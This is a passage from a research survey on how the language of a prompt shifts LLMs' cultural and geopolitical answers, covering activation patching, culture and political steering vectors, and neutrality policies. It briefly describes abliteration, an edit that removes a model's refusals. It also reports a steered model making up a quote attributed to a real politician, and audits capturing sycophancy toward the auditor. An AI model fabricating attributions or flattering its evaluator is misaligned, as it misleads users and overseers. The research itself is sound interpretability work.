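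*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a test of a feature linked to the Chinese government's positions. The researchers strengthened and weakened the feature while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 answered 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan's status. Another model judged how closely the answers followed Beijing's line. The test measures political answers, but the feature is tied to a political position rather than to a language.

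The closest thing to a direct test is *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), which studies how answers about Taiwan differ between traditional and simplified Chinese. It first applies abliteration, an edit that stops a model from refusing requests, and finds that the bias between scripts remains. It then adds directions to the edited model, including the average difference between activations for traditional and simplified prompts. Like a language-specific neuron, this direction is tied to a way of writing, but the study uses it to examine a geopolitical position.

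The same study also builds a steering vector for the position itself, using 144 pairs of prompts that end in an answer. In each pair, one answer sides with the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name, and the other with the People's Republic. The study describes the result as "a small gain that cuts both ways". The vector for Taiwan's side was more similar across traditional Chinese, simplified Chinese and English when the prompts called the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)".

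If the model already leans differently in traditional and simplified Chinese, the direction between the scripts, computed as the average difference between prompts about Taiwan, will include some of that lean. Computing the direction from neutral text, such as weather reports in both scripts, would avoid this.

No published experiment appears to have removed or amplified language-specific neurons and then measured which side a model takes in a geopolitical dispute. Audits can't replace such an experiment, because changing the language also changes which body of text the model associates with the prompt, as Mehmetcik notes about the wargame.

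Bladon and Bent's scenarios would suit such an experiment. Mistral's chat model scored −2.77 for China in English but only about −0.13 in Chinese. Researchers could ask the questions in Chinese while setting the Chinese-specific neurons to their usual values on English text. If those neurons cause the difference, the score should move towards −2.77.

This direction is more informative than the reverse, because damaged comprehension couldn't easily explain a move away from zero. If researchers activated the Chinese neurons during an English prompt and the score rose to zero, they couldn't tell whether the intervention had changed the model's position or damaged its comprehension.

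The researchers should choose neurons by how much the model's performance drops without them, measured on text unrelated to politics. *CRANE* (2026) takes this approach, counting neurons as language-specific only if changing them harms performance in one language much more than in others. According to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026), Le and Li found that neurons selected by entropy scored close to zero on a direct test of this kind. This conflicts with the damage that Tang and colleagues reported, so the result could depend on the choice of method.

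Replacing neurons' values with their averages from other languages is also more reliable than setting them to zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 63–72% of the neurons selected by its method have a negative average activation in their own language. Zero can be within the normal range for these neurons, so setting them to zero may do nothing. Replacing their values had the full effect.

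The model should also answer factual questions about each scenario in Chinese. Here are three possible outcomes with invented numbers:

| Score for China | Factual questions correct | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 95% | The Chinese neurons cause most of the difference |
| −0.1 | 95% | The difference arises elsewhere |
| −0.1 | 40% | The model no longer understands the scenarios, so the test is inconclusive |

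For comparison, the researchers should change the same number of randomly chosen neurons that are as active on Chinese text as the targeted ones. They should also have the model write out its answers, since Mistral put little probability on the letters A and B in English.

If the Chinese neurons had no effect, researchers could start from differences in the model's answers across languages instead. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) does this for facts. It compares the languages in which a model answers a question correctly with those in which it answers wrongly, then switches off the parts of the network that differ between the two groups. For Crimea, the groups would be the languages in which the model answers "Russia" and those in which it answers "Ukraine".

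## Finding and steering a model's cultural default

Floro and Benedetto found that models encode more about cultural links than they use. A model can also encode a local fact but leave it out of its answer when asked in the local language. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they specified pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there.

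They call a prompt implicit if only its language hints at a culture, and explicit if it names the country, usually in a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Their test covers English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question has two possible answers, one American and one from a country where people speak the language. The "local" answer is the one that fits the country. One question asks for the most common alcoholic drink "around here" and offers rakı and whiskey.

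### How large the gap is

Veselovsky and colleagues define the explicit–implicit gap as

gap = local answers with the country named, in English − local answers without it, in the local language

The gap was above 10 percentage points in most of the seven models tested. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in the 27B version, and from 37 points in Llama 3.1 8B to 20 in the 70B version. The widest gap was 68 points, for Aya 8B in Bengali, although Aya was built to be multilingual.

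The formula changes both the language and the mention of the country, so Aya's weak Bengali could explain part of its gap. But it can't explain the gap in general, because naming the United States in an English prompt also makes American answers much more common.

Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers depends heavily on the kind of question. These are the percentages, where guessing would score 50.

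| Questions about | Language only | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| The user's name | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| Customs, from the CulturalBench dataset | 75.2 | 86.0 |

The city questions inflate the gap, because a model that has just read "I live in Turkey" can choose Istanbul over Chicago from geography alone. The gap is 11 points on CulturalBench, which comes closest to testing knowledge of a culture.

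Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o declined to guess on 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. The benchmark counts these refusals as errors, although declining is sensible when a stranger asks for their own name.

A much subtler hint than a country's name can also narrow the gap. When Veselovsky and colleagues put a single word before the question, such as "baklava" or "lira" for Turkey, the gap shrank greatly in every model and language.

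### Copying activations between two prompts

To find where an answer becomes tied to a culture, they used activation patching on Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. One of their examples asks for a common name "here" and offers George and Sergey. In English the model picks George. The Russian version is a translation, except that it labels the options A and B instead of 1 and 2. The test then goes as follows:

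1. Run the Russian prompt and save the activations at its last word piece after a given layer.
2. Run the English prompt up to the same layer.
3. Replace the activations at its last word piece with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record how likely each answer label is.
5. Repeat for every layer.

The different labels make it possible to tell three outcomes apart.

| Where the copy goes in | What happens | Likely reason |
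|---|---|---|
| Early layers | The model still answers "1" (George) | Later layers read the English prompt again and overwrite the copy |
| Middle layers | "2" (Sergey) becomes more likely | The copy carries a preference for the local name, but no label yet |
| Late layers | The model answers "B" | The Russian run had already settled on its own label |

The answer "2" is the informative one because only the English prompt uses that label, while the preference for Sergey came from the Russian prompt. The probability of "2" jumped at about layer 23 and fell at about layer 30. Between those layers, the model seems to represent a culturally fitting choice that it hasn't yet turned into a specific token.

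Veselovsky and colleagues then copied activations between two prompts in the same language, one of which named the country. The effect rose and fell at the same layers as before, but was stronger. They conclude that both kinds of cue work through a common mechanism, and that the language alone may not give the model enough information.

In the example, Sergey comes second in both prompts, so the copied activations could encode "choose the second option" rather than "choose the Russian name". Listing the names in the opposite order in the Russian prompt would distinguish these explanations. The test also covers only the last word piece, so it shows where the choice is ready for use, but the model may have recognised the culture much earlier.

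### Building a vector for a culture

If the choice is encoded in the activations at those layers, adding a vector there should change it. Veselovsky and colleagues computed such a vector as the usual difference of averages, using pairs of prompts that ask the same question with and without naming the country. Both prompts in a pair are in the same language, so the language largely cancels out. They made three versions for each country: one from English pairs, one from pairs translated into the country's language, and one from only the translated questions about names. They then added a multiple of the vector, at most twice its length, at a single layer while the model answered. Steering worked from around layer 19 to about layer 28, which roughly matches the patching result.

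The table shows the share of local answers in percent. "Shared" is a vector averaged from the other countries.

| Country | Language only | English pairs | Translated pairs | Names only | Shared | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 71.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 63.8 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
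| Turkey | 56.0 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 66.4 | 89.5 |

On average, the vectors from translated pairs closed a little under half of the gap, and the vectors from English pairs closed about 40%. These figures probably overstate the vectors' effect slightly, because they come from the best layer and strength for each country.

Vectors built only from English text also made answers more local in the other prompt languages, so the direction for "this user lives in Russia" seems to be much the same whether the prompt is in English or Russian. Subtracting a vector made answers more American.

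Veselovsky and colleagues also built vectors by subtracting the English version of a question from its translation, without naming a country in either. These raised local answers by about 8 points on average, compared with 16 for vectors based on naming the country. The direction that separates Russian text from English text is therefore a poor substitute for the one that separates a Russian setting from an unspecified one. This is a reason to be cautious about the neuron experiments, which mostly looked for differences between languages.

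A steering vector built from names alone also affected answers on other subjects, but unevenly. It raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. On CulturalBench, the increase was only from 75.2% to 76.9%, and vectors built from all the question types did little better. Steering seems to change what the model infers about who is asking more than it changes the model's answers about customs.

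### Does one vector serve several cultures?

The shared vector for Russian prompts contains nothing from the Russian pairs, yet it made answers more Russian. It could represent "not American", since one of the two options was always American. For the United States, the shared vector worked best when the researchers subtracted it, which supports this interpretation.

They therefore repeated the test with five options, one from each country, so guessing would score 20%. The shared vector raised Russian answers to Russian prompts from 28.6% to 56.5%, about as much as Russia's own vector did. This time, adding the vector also raised American answers to English prompts, from 21.9% to 37.1%, which would not happen if it only meant "not American". More plausibly, the vector makes the model rely more on the cue from the prompt's language. The effect was weak in French (from 23.3% to 29.2%), and naming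 the country worked far better than any vector, producing that country's answer 84% to 91% of the time. Veselovsky and colleagues call the evidence for a universal vector preliminary.

The five-option test also raises doubts about an American default. When the question was in English and named no country, Gemma chose the American answer barely more often than chance. If there is a default on these questions, it is closer to "no particular place" than to the United States.

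### Stereotypes and wrong neighbours

Models wrote less varied texts when the prompt named a country. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short texts, such as a bedtime story or a recipe, and measured the average similarity between versions. For Gemma 2 9B, the average over the five languages was 0.33 with the language alone, 0.37 with the country named and 0.34 with steering.

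GPT-4o also judged which of two texts relied more on clichés about a culture. In English, texts from explicit prompts scored 0.40 and steered texts scored 0.16. Steering's advantage is much less certain in other languages. The scores were nearly equal in Bengali (0.13 and 0.11), and in French the steered texts were more stereotyped. GPT-4o rated the steered texts as more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish, but only the Bengali difference was well outside the margins of error. No one from these cultures read the texts. The study also has no separate test of fluency or general knowledge, so it can't rule out the kind of damage that intervening on language neurons caused.

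The published samples show that the steering is imprecise. When the researchers asked in English for a traditional dance, the Turkish vector produced the dabke, which the output described as a dance of the Levant. The vector for Bangladesh produced Bharatanatyam, a classical dance from Tamil Nadu in India. When they asked for a local recipe, the Russian vector produced borscht, which the output described as a Ukrainian soup. These vectors seem to represent a region as much as a country. Steering that can't separate Russian cooking from Ukrainian is unlikely to be precise enough for a dispute between the two countries.

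### Language as a weak cue

Other work also suggests that changing the language does little to make a model adopt its speakers' values. The magazine The Argument gave models survey questions in six languages, including Hindi, Arabic and Chinese. In every language, the models strongly disagreed that men are better suited to leadership than women and that a son's education should come before a daughter's. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, compared one model's moral judgements with surveys of real populations. The model's answers varied with the language, but did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

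Language may thus be only a weak cue to a model's cultural setting, which a sentence, a single word or a vector can also change in English. If geopolitical positions depend on the same setting, adding "I live in Russia" to an English question about Crimea should shift the answer at least as much as asking in Russian does. An earlier result is consistent with this: GPT-4 became more biased on BorderLines when instructed to answer as a citizen of the country whose language it was using, so the language alone had not had the full effect.

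Still, "I live in Russia" only tells the model where the user lives, without telling it to adopt a point of view as a persona instruction does. Veselovsky and colleagues did not test geopolitical disputes, and Waight and colleagues found a way for bias to arise without any cultural setting, in which scripted news changes what a model predicts after particular tokens. Adding the Russian vector while the model answers an English question about Crimea would be a simple test of whether the cultural setting matters.

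### Why pumpkins differ from borders

Veselovsky and colleagues treat GPT-4o's answer of "orange" as a failure because it didn't change with the language. That is compatible with Li and colleagues treating GPT-4's answers about Crimea as a failure because they did change.

"Green", as an answer adapted to a Japanese reader, is short for "in Japan, pumpkins are usually green", which is true in every language. "Crimea belongs to Russia" can't be expanded in the same way, because adding "in Russia" changes the claim to a report of what people or officials there believe.

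This leaves open what a model should say about the border. Developers, governments and researchers have given three kinds of answer.

#### One answer in every language

On this view, the facts of a dispute don't depend on who is asking, and a company that serves many countries shouldn't tell each of them what it wants to hear. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to this principle for products such as ChatGPT. Adapting a product to a country may change its language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". OpenAI has also promised never to deliberately compromise ChatGPT's objectivity through system messages, the instructions that come before a conversation.

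OpenAI revised the underlying rules in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the binding "red-line" principles did not change. 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity also remains a strong default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what they would prefer. This would forbid treating a question about Crimea asked in Russian as a request for Russia's answer.

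OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the aim these rules describe. In the earlier audits, GPT-5.2 gave Ko consistent answers about Taiwan, while ChatGPT 5.2 gave Smirnov two very different descriptions of the same Ukrainian activists.

A model that gives the same answer in every language can still favor the views of one part of the world. The uniform answers that The Argument found, for example, were secular and liberal in every language. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) raises this issue about the document that sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. Particular groups of people write such documents, so a model that follows one may reflect their culture.

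#### An answer fitted to the audience

People who want models adapted to each country object to the same company's assumptions being translated for everyone. OpenAI reports that governments consistently ask for systems they can shape, and says that a locally relevant system should respect local laws and reflect local norms and values. Its programme for governments, launched in 2025, promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country", according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). One pilot adapts ChatGPT to the Estonian school curriculum. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised Model Spec also adds a default of following relevant social norms.

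This is hard to dispute for school exams, manners or marriage law, but it causes problems when a curriculum or law includes a territorial claim. When OpenAI leaves something out for legal reasons, its policy is to tell the user what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the content. If a country banned any mention of a rival's claim to an island, a student there would learn that something was missing, but not what the rival claims.

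Even if it is acceptable for a model to adapt its position on disputes to its audience, the prompt language should not control how it adapts. Many Ukrainians speak Russian, and people write French in both Paris and Bamako. A model that matched its position to the language would give Russian-speaking Ukrainians the Russian government's view of their own country. An audience may also disagree with its government, and where the state controls the press, a model has learned far more about the government's opinions.

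#### An account of who holds which view

The remaining option is to describe the dispute without settling it. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, turns this into something measurable, which he calls "maximum equal approval". Researchers would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The best answer has the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, with the same percentage on each side. Here is an example with invented numbers for an island that two countries claim:

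| Answer | Approval in country A | Approval in country B |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to A | 90% | 5% |
| "It is disputed" | 40% | 40% |
| Says who governs it and gives each side's main argument | 65% | 65% |

The last answer is the best. The short answer, "It is disputed", is just as balanced, but more people on both sides feel that it leaves out their case. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

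He thinks a model may persuade people with better arguments, but not by leaving out key facts or perspectives. He rejects the simpler rule that a model should never change anyone's mind, because such a model would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the facts favoured one side.

Approval is a weaker guide when one side's case rests on a falsehood. Many people who believe that the Bucha massacre was staged would reject any answer that called this false, and an answer could win their approval by being vague about the evidence. The risk is real, since the European Leadership Network found that chatbots sometimes present clear facts as competing perspectives. Stray concedes that his rule won't always give an ideal result and offers it as a democratic default when more specific knowledge is lacking. The rule suits the question of who has a right to an island better than the question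 of who governs it, which a model can answer directly.

This view is also harder to audit, because a fair account of both claims earns no credit in a forced choice like the one in BorderLines.

### Where tone becomes substance

OpenAI's policy depends on separating tone from substance, and data from Claude show how hard that is. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in 20 languages. Claude marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each reply expressed, and the researchers grouped values that tend to occur together into four scales. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

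The largest difference between languages was on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked and praised people's ideas more often. In English and Russian it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in the values Claude expressed. Claude also did the labelling, and it may mistake ordinary politeness in Hindi for special warmth.

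Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask Claude for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian. They could come away with different impressions of how good the plan is, even if Claude lists the same strengths and weaknesses. Such differences in manner could also affect whether a model corrects false political claims. If two users repeat the same false claim about a war, a model that challenges assumptions more in Russian than in Arabic may correct the Russian speaker but not the Arabic speaker. This is a guess, because Anthropic didn't measure geopolitical positions.

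Anthropic has not decided how much of the variation is desirable. Claude's constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary between languages, and the company says that deciding this would require weighing the views of the people who speak them. Stray's survey offers one way to gather those views. Researchers could translate each of a model's Russian and Ukrainian answers about Crimea into the other language, then show every version to readers on each side without revealing its original language. If Ukrainian readers found the answer originally written in Russian less fair, the prompt language would have changed more than the tone.

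## Steering political positions across languages

Veselovsky and colleagues used culture vectors to change which country a model's answers about names, drinks and customs fitted. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) studied political opinions instead. They measured how much seven models' answers to political questions vary with the prompt language, then tried to shift the answers of one model and tested whether a vector built from English text also works in other languages.

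### The Political Compass in fourteen languages

Both parts of the study use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can agree or disagree with each statement, strongly or not, but can't stay neutral. A weighted sum of the answers gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

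The questionnaire exists in all 14 languages of the study, which include English, Russian, Turkish, Persian and Slovenian. Gurgurov and colleagues placed each statement in eleven prompts, such as "What is your view on the following proposition", and machine-translated the prompts. Each model therefore answered the questionnaire eleven times per language.

Scores differed significantly between languages in every model. English answers were usually among the most libertarian-left, especially in the larger models. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian were often closer to the centre or further right, and Aya Expanse 8B scored as right-wing and authoritarian in Turkish.

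Fourteen languages make 91 pairs. The table shows how many pairs differed significantly on each axis, by model size.

| Model family | Axis | 8B | 14B | 32B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse | Economic | 36 | – | 44 | – |
| Aya Expanse | Social | 28 | – | 53 | – |
| Llama 3.1 | Economic | 2 | – | – | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 | Social | 19 | – | – | 31 |
| Qwen 3 | Economic | 13 | 31 | 33 | – |
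| Qwen 3 | Social | 16 | 49 | 43 | – |

The number of language pairs that differ mostly rises with model size. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models represent ideology with finer distinctions between languages, but larger models may simply give steadier scores, which makes small differences easier to detect. A pair counts as different whenever the eleven scores in one language are consistently above the eleven in the other, however small the gap. Aya 32B has almost twice as many differing pairs on the social axis as Aya 8B, yet its languages are closer together on the political compass, nearly all in a tight libertarian-left cluster.

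### What a compass score can show

Critics of the test object mainly to the forced choice. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the statements and the four options without requiring them to choose one. Even the model that chose most often failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and three of the four GPT models never picked one. In a sample of the replies that picked no option, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

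Forced answers also depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state your opinion". Across ten wordings it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements, and its answers changed again when it could write freely. Gurgurov and colleagues used eleven prompts, which averages out much of the effect of wording, but every prompt still forces a choice by telling the model to give only one.

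Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, also tested models in 14 languages, but varied the order of the options, the answer labels and the instructions as well. Language still had a significant effect on the scores. They interpret this effect as measurement drift, not as a sign that the models reason differently for each culture.

The order of the options matters because a model can get a political score without using the statements. Debevc and colleagues calculated that a model that always picked the first option would score 4.4 points from the centre on the social axis. Averaging that result with one from a test with the options and labels reversed would put the model exactly at the centre. The smallest model they tested, with one billion parameters, answered no more consistently than one that ignored the statements. Larger models may therefore score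 further left partly because they are better at taking the test.

Weak comprehension could also affect the comparison between languages, as in Chupilkin's audit. Llama 3.1 70B's answers in Turkish and Slovenian were among the most centrist, and the model officially supports neither language. But weak comprehension can't be the whole explanation, because Aya Expanse does support Turkish, and its Turkish answers also stood apart from those in other languages.

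*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent basis for comparison, citing evidence that models lean the same way on other political questionnaires. This is a reasonable argument for using the test to compare a model before and after steering, provided that steering changes the model's politics and not how it handles questionnaires. That condition may not hold. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on politically neutral text shifted its scores much as fine-tuning on political text did.

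### Building a vector from attention heads

Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, in five steps:

1. They ran 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts, all in English, through the model and recorded the output of every head.
2. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the head's output alone whether a text is liberal or conservative.
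3. They selected the 256 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, they subtracted the average output for conservative texts, μ₀, from the average for liberal texts, μ₁, and scaled the result to length 1.
5. While the model answered the questionnaire, they added a multiple of this direction to the head's output x.

The last two steps are

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

x ← x + α × σ × v

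where σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along v, and α sets the strength. Reversing v pushes the model towards the conservative side.

The best probe classified 90% of texts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In English, steering at α = 25 moved the scores in the intended direction for all eleven prompts, whether the push was liberal or conservative. An α of 25 is a very strong push, since it moves each selected head by 25 times its normal variation along v.

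A perturbation without political content would be unlikely to produce the expected shift in both directions, but a vector that made the model agree with more statements might. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counts 36 right-leaning statements in the questionnaire and 20 left-leaning ones, so agreeing more often would tend to move a model right, and disagreeing more often would tend to move it left. Reversing half of the statements would separate a change in agreement from a change in political position.

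Free text provides better evidence that such vectors affect opinions. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) had three older models begin a statement by each of 552 American politicians, and trained probes to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. For politicians the probes had not seen, the best probes' rankings had a correlation of about 0.85 with the voting records. The same probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80, so they had picked up more than memorised voting scores.

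Kim and colleagues then used the probes' weights as steering vectors while the models wrote short essays on nine issues, including immigration and gun control. GPT-4o rated the essays, after its ratings of a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the American political spectrum. Stronger steering toward conservative positions generally produced more conservative essays, with a correlation of 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering therefore works beyond multiple-choice questions, at least in English, although its effect varied considerably from essay to essay.

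They also found that intervening in the middle to last layers had almost no effect. This is a problem for the later study, where the best probe was in layer 30 of 32 and many other accurate ones were in layers 26 to 31. Choosing heads by probe accuracy may select many that carry information about ideology but don't influence the answer.

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026) shows that a probe can predict a politician's ideology even when the model isn't expressing a political view. When the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B only to spell a politician's name backwards, the best probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.68 with the politician's ideology, compared with 0.88 when the prompt asked for a political statement. Much of what the probe detects is evidently an association with the name.

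### From English to four other languages

Gurgurov and colleagues then added the vectors built from English texts while the model answered in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The scores shifted in these languages too, so the model seems to represent the difference between left and right in partly the same way across languages.

Nourji found similar evidence across political systems by repeating the probing with members of the European Parliament, using their voting records. The ranking of heads by accuracy was nearly the same as for American politicians, with a correlation of 0.92 in Llama 3.1 8B, though the best European probe was less accurate, at 0.67. All the prompts were in English, so this result doesn't show that the heads work alike in different languages.

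Nadeem, Seth and colleagues argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) that political directions do not line up between languages and that steering should correct for this first. They rotate each language's activations to match the English ones as closely as possible, then apply a single vector to every language. Their claim is compatible with the transfer from English if the directions only partly overlap. Suppose the English and Turkish directions are 60 degrees apart. A push of 25 along the English direction then moves the model 12.5 along the Turkish one (25 × cos 60°) and 21.7 at right angles to it (25 × sin 60°). The Turkish answers would shift politically, but most of the push would alter something else.

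Even a steering vector that shifts scores equally in every language would leave the differences between languages unchanged. If a model scores −5 in English and −1 in Turkish, and the vector adds 3 to both, the new scores are −2 and +2. The average is now neutral, but the scores are still 4 points apart. Closing that gap requires shifting each language by a different amount.

Nadeem and colleagues aim to close the gap between languages by steering the model more strongly when it is confident and less when it is unsure. In their tests on two models with 7 billion parameters, the differences between languages shrank sharply and most languages ended up near zero. But their stance score for a language averages how strongly the model agrees or disagrees with the statements, so a model with firm left-wing views could score zero by agreeing with half of them and rejecting the rest. A model that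 answered at random could also score zero, and their automatic measure of quality, based on length, coherence and vocabulary, wouldn't distinguish the two.

### When steering removes the answers

Steering also made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer without choosing an option. The table shows the average number of unusable answers out of 62 for each steering direction.

| Language | No steering | Conservative, α = 25 | Liberal, α = 25 | Conservative, α = 30 | Liberal, α = 30 |
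|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

Missing answers can look like a change of opinion. If they count as zero and are spread evenly over the statements, they pull the score toward zero, as misread statements did in Chupilkin's audit. In Romanian, the strongest steering toward conservative positions removed 60% of the answers. A score of −4 would then move 2.4 points to the right, to about −1.6, even if the remaining answers stayed the same.

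The test's few economic statements make this worse. Debevc and colleagues worked out the scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website, and found that only 18 statements affect the economic score. Moving one of them from one extreme to the other changes the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social statement, so a few missing economic answers can noticeably shift a model's economic score.

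However, missing answers don't explain all of the transfer. At α = 25, the model answered almost every statement in Slovenian under both the liberal and conservative pushes. The same was true in Turkish under the conservative push and, to a lesser extent, in Romanian under the liberal push. Slovenian is the best evidence that the English vectors work in another language. The conservative shift in Romanian is the weakest, because missing answers alone could produce much of it.

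A steered model could respond to every statement and still give poor answers if it kept choosing the same option. Gurgurov and colleagues ruled this out for the unsteered models by counting how often each one agreed and disagreed. Repeating this count after steering would show whether the Slovenian answers still depend on the statements.

They suggest that the differences between languages may reflect how much training text the model had in each, but this fits the results poorly. French has far more text online than Slovenian, and Llama 3.1 officially supports it, yet steering caused many more missing answers in French. The amount of text also can't explain why a liberal push removed half of the Turkish answers while a conservative push removed almost none. A partial mismatch between the English and Turkish directions might explain this, if the part of the push that doesn't align with the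 Turkish direction disrupted the answer format only when the push was liberal.

### From left and right to countries

Only 7 of the 62 statements are about the respondent's country and the world. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes one of them, which says that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. The study shows that steering can shift political opinions in several languages, but it did not measure geopolitical bias, because none of the seven statements is about which of two countries is right in a dispute.

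A left–right vector might still affect geopolitical answers, but a vector that works on one political task may not work on another. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested how well such directions transfer to other tasks. According to Nourji, they transferred to detecting political bias but not to simulating how people vote. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) learns a separate vector for each political dimension instead of a single left–right vector.

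The closest test on international topics, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), used the same Llama model in English. It recorded the model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. A trained probe in layer 18 scored a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. Scoring tweets by the difference between the two parties' average activations did so only 71.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A difference of averages may therefore be a crude measure of partisanship. Gurgurov and colleagues used this kind of direction for each head, although their texts and layers were different.

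Tam steered the model along the probe's direction as it completed 150 openings on contested issues, some of them international. The model wrote that Medicare for All, a public health insurance proposal, would be fairer and more effective when it was steered left. When steered right, it called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers and attributed the words to a real Republican congressman, who apparently never said them. The model made up claims like this even at the lowest strength tested. A multiple-choice test would miss these fabrications because it doesn't require the model to give reasons.

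Removing the partisan direction didn't reliably make the model neutral either. Its completion about Medicare for All still read like a conservative argument, and its completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left.

The published examples are about American politics, and a direction that separates Republicans from Democrats has no obvious meaning in the Spratly Islands dispute, since Vietnam's claim is no more liberal than China's. American parties do differ on the war in Ukraine, so steering along that direction might change the answers, but they would reflect an American partisan's view of the war and not necessarily a Russian or Ukrainian one.

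Researchers would have to build a vector for a dispute from texts that take each country's side, as in the experiment on Taiwan's status, which produced only a small gain. They could start with Chupilkin's ten pairs of statements about the war, which already exist in 112 languages. They could build the vector from nine of the English pairs and test it on the tenth in Russian, Ukrainian and Mandarin, leaving out each pair in turn. Larger models also need testing, because all the left–right steering experiments described here used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

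## Prompts, steering vectors and fine-tuning compared

Manev used the chat version of Gemma 3 12B to compare steering with prompting and further training. He asked it questions in English and tried to get the same answers it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

The questions cover seven kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation, religion, citizenship or city of origin. Manev took the people and places from the dataset behind *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025), rechecked the facts, and deliberately included some contentious cases. The model answered each question ten times at each of two randomness settings. GPT-5.1 then converted every answer to a standard English form, so that *Schauspielerin* and "actress" counted as the same answer.

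The share of the ten runs that produced each answer forms a distribution. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares two such distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

The sums run over all the answers. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

The dataset includes the chess champion Boris Spassky, who held both Russian and French citizenship. Suppose the model answers "Russia" eight times and "France" twice in English, and the reverse in German. M is then 0.5 for each country. The first sum is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.28. The second is the same, so the distance is √0.28 = 0.53. If an intervention changed the English answers to five for each country, the distance would fall to 0.27.

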